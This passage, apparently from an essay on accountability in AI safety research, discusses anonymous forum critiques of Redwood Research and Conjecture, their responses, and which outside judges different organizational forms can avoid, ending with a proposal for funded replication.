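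Redwood's chief executive agreed with much of this. He wrote that scaling up too quickly had been Redwood's most important error, that it had hurt some employees, and that the rate of research output was too low. He also wrote that two people who worked at Open Philanthropy had raised concerns with him about this several times. Redwood's closeness to Open Philanthropy had therefore produced good advice from people with the expertise to see the problem and some power over the budget. But Redwood did not act on the advice in time, and it stayed private until an outsider complained.

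He disagreed with the critics on other points. They had said that Redwood could have predicted the failure of its injury project by reading the earlier literature, but he replied that Redwood had reviewed that literature and consulted experts. He also thought Redwood's most significant output was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a model. The critics had been most impressed by a different paper, which a major conference had accepted.

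When NeurIPS asked people who had written several papers together to rank them, the coauthors disagreed on which was better about a third of the time. If coauthors disagree this often about their own papers, an outsider's ranking of an organization's papers is unlikely to settle which are better.

The academic who advised Redwood objected to the critics' whole approach, arguing that it would make almost any ambitious project look bad in its early years. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had picked a reasonable problem but should have realized sooner that its methods weren't working. The critics agreed that the problem was reasonable and changed the post to make this clearer. Some of them also revised their opinion of a Redwood leader whose research skills the academic had defended.

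### Conjecture, and judging a company from outside

The second critique, in June 2023, was about Conjecture, a company whose chief executive was Leahy. It had raised about $10 million in 2022, mainly from commercial investors, and had grown from four people to at least 22. The critics thought that all of its public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a main conference paper. They also complained that its posts often left out the evidence for claims or the researchers' confidence in them.

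Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point unless the critics rewrote it. It said they had relied on outdated plans and had referred to private conversations too vaguely for it to respond. It also agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already written about this publicly.

Conjecture had a point about the private conversations. The critics had relied partly on confidential sources to question Leahy's trustworthiness, and readers could not check those claims. But Conjecture's secrecy also made its research hard to judge. It withheld details of its new research plan because it thought some safety ideas could be dangerous if they spread, so the critics could only say that the plan looked extremely difficult. An organization may have good reasons for secrecy, but it can't expect outsiders to credit work they haven't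 seen.

A commenter defended Conjecture, arguing that it had clearly labeled most of its posts as preliminary and that researchers who aim for rare big successes will produce many failures first. Another commenter asked how funders should choose between such organizations if early results didn't count. That question has no good answer, but the defense was stronger than it may have looked at the time. One of Conjecture's short posts was about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to understand. Over the following year, these became one of the most popular tools in interpretability. Other researchers deserve much of the credit, and popularity doesn't prove that a method works, but 2023 was too early to judge that line of research.

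In response to the debate, the critics softened their tone, removed details from a private conversation, and made their advice to job seekers more specific. The debate also led the commenter who had defended Conjecture to accept their advice against working there, though not their wording. No funder said in either discussion that it would change its funding as a result. Conjecture had already failed to raise much from the donors who read the forum, and its investors had other ways of judging a company.

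Public criticism also takes time and may hurt the careers of the people who write it. The critics of Redwood, who wrote under the name Omega, said their post took at least 50 hours. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing their names would be "professionally unwise", so they could not list the work on a résumé. Their caution is understandable in a field where a few donors provide so much of the funding.

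Anonymity has drawbacks for everyone else. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response on the same forum, objects that anonymity is "a very obvious vector for abuse", and asks the critics to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The request is reasonable, because a rival for the same grants could write an identical post, and the critics themselves had warned readers not to assume that they had nothing to gain. But full disclosure would probably have identified them, because so few people work in the field. A trusted third party could check the critics' interests and publish only a summary.

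When Omega later discussed the backlash in *Omega's Shortform*, one reader wrote that he strongly disagreed with both critiques but still wanted more people to scrutinize safety organizations, and he offered feedback on future posts. Two people working in their spare time can't scrutinize a whole field, though, and they are unlikely to keep going for long if each post brings weeks of argument.

### Which judges can each form avoid?

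No legal form requires an organization to show its research to any of these five judges. Its funding sources and its researchers' career needs mostly determine which ones it can't avoid.

| Form | Judges it usually has to face | Judges it can usually avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Grantmakers and other donors | Peer reviewers, replicators, paying users |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Donors, and the sponsor on how it spends money | Peer reviewers, replicators, paying users |
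| Ordinary company or PBC | Customers and investors | Peer reviewers, replicators, and grantmakers if it needs no grants |
| University laboratory | Peer reviewers and grantmakers | Replicators, paying users |
| Government institute | Ministers and officials, and whoever in government uses its work | Grantmakers, peer reviewers, replicators |
| Team inside an AI company | Managers, and colleagues who use its work | Nearly everyone outside the company |

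Redwood and Conjecture differed mainly in who could cut off their money. Redwood depended on one large grantmaker that had read its plans and knew its staff. It could put off publishing because its main funder already had access to its work. Conjecture turned to commercial investors after safety donors had mostly declined to fund it. If one group of funders judges a company unfavorably, the company may therefore just turn to another group that asks different questions.

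University researchers face the most peer review because their careers depend on publications, though a tenured professor can ignore a rejection more easily than a student can. Researchers at companies and nonprofits may also submit papers, but they can choose which ones. A company that submits its three best papers and keeps seven weak ones private will appear to outsiders to have an excellent record.

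Any organization can attract public critics, and none has to answer them. Critics can find more information about a charity or a public university than about a private company, which can disclose almost nothing. Nonprofits may therefore look worse than companies simply because more of their problems are visible.

Replicators are the easiest judges to avoid, because organizations of every form can refuse to share their materials and few people have a reason to ask for them. A funder could change this by setting aside part of a grant for outsiders to repeat the most important experiments. For a $10 million grant, 5% would pay two researchers $250,000 each for a year. The grant agreement would have to require the grantee to share its code and transcripts with them, and let someone other than the grantee choose what they repeat. A customer could ask for the same terms in a contract, but it would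 have to care about flaws that might never affect its own business.
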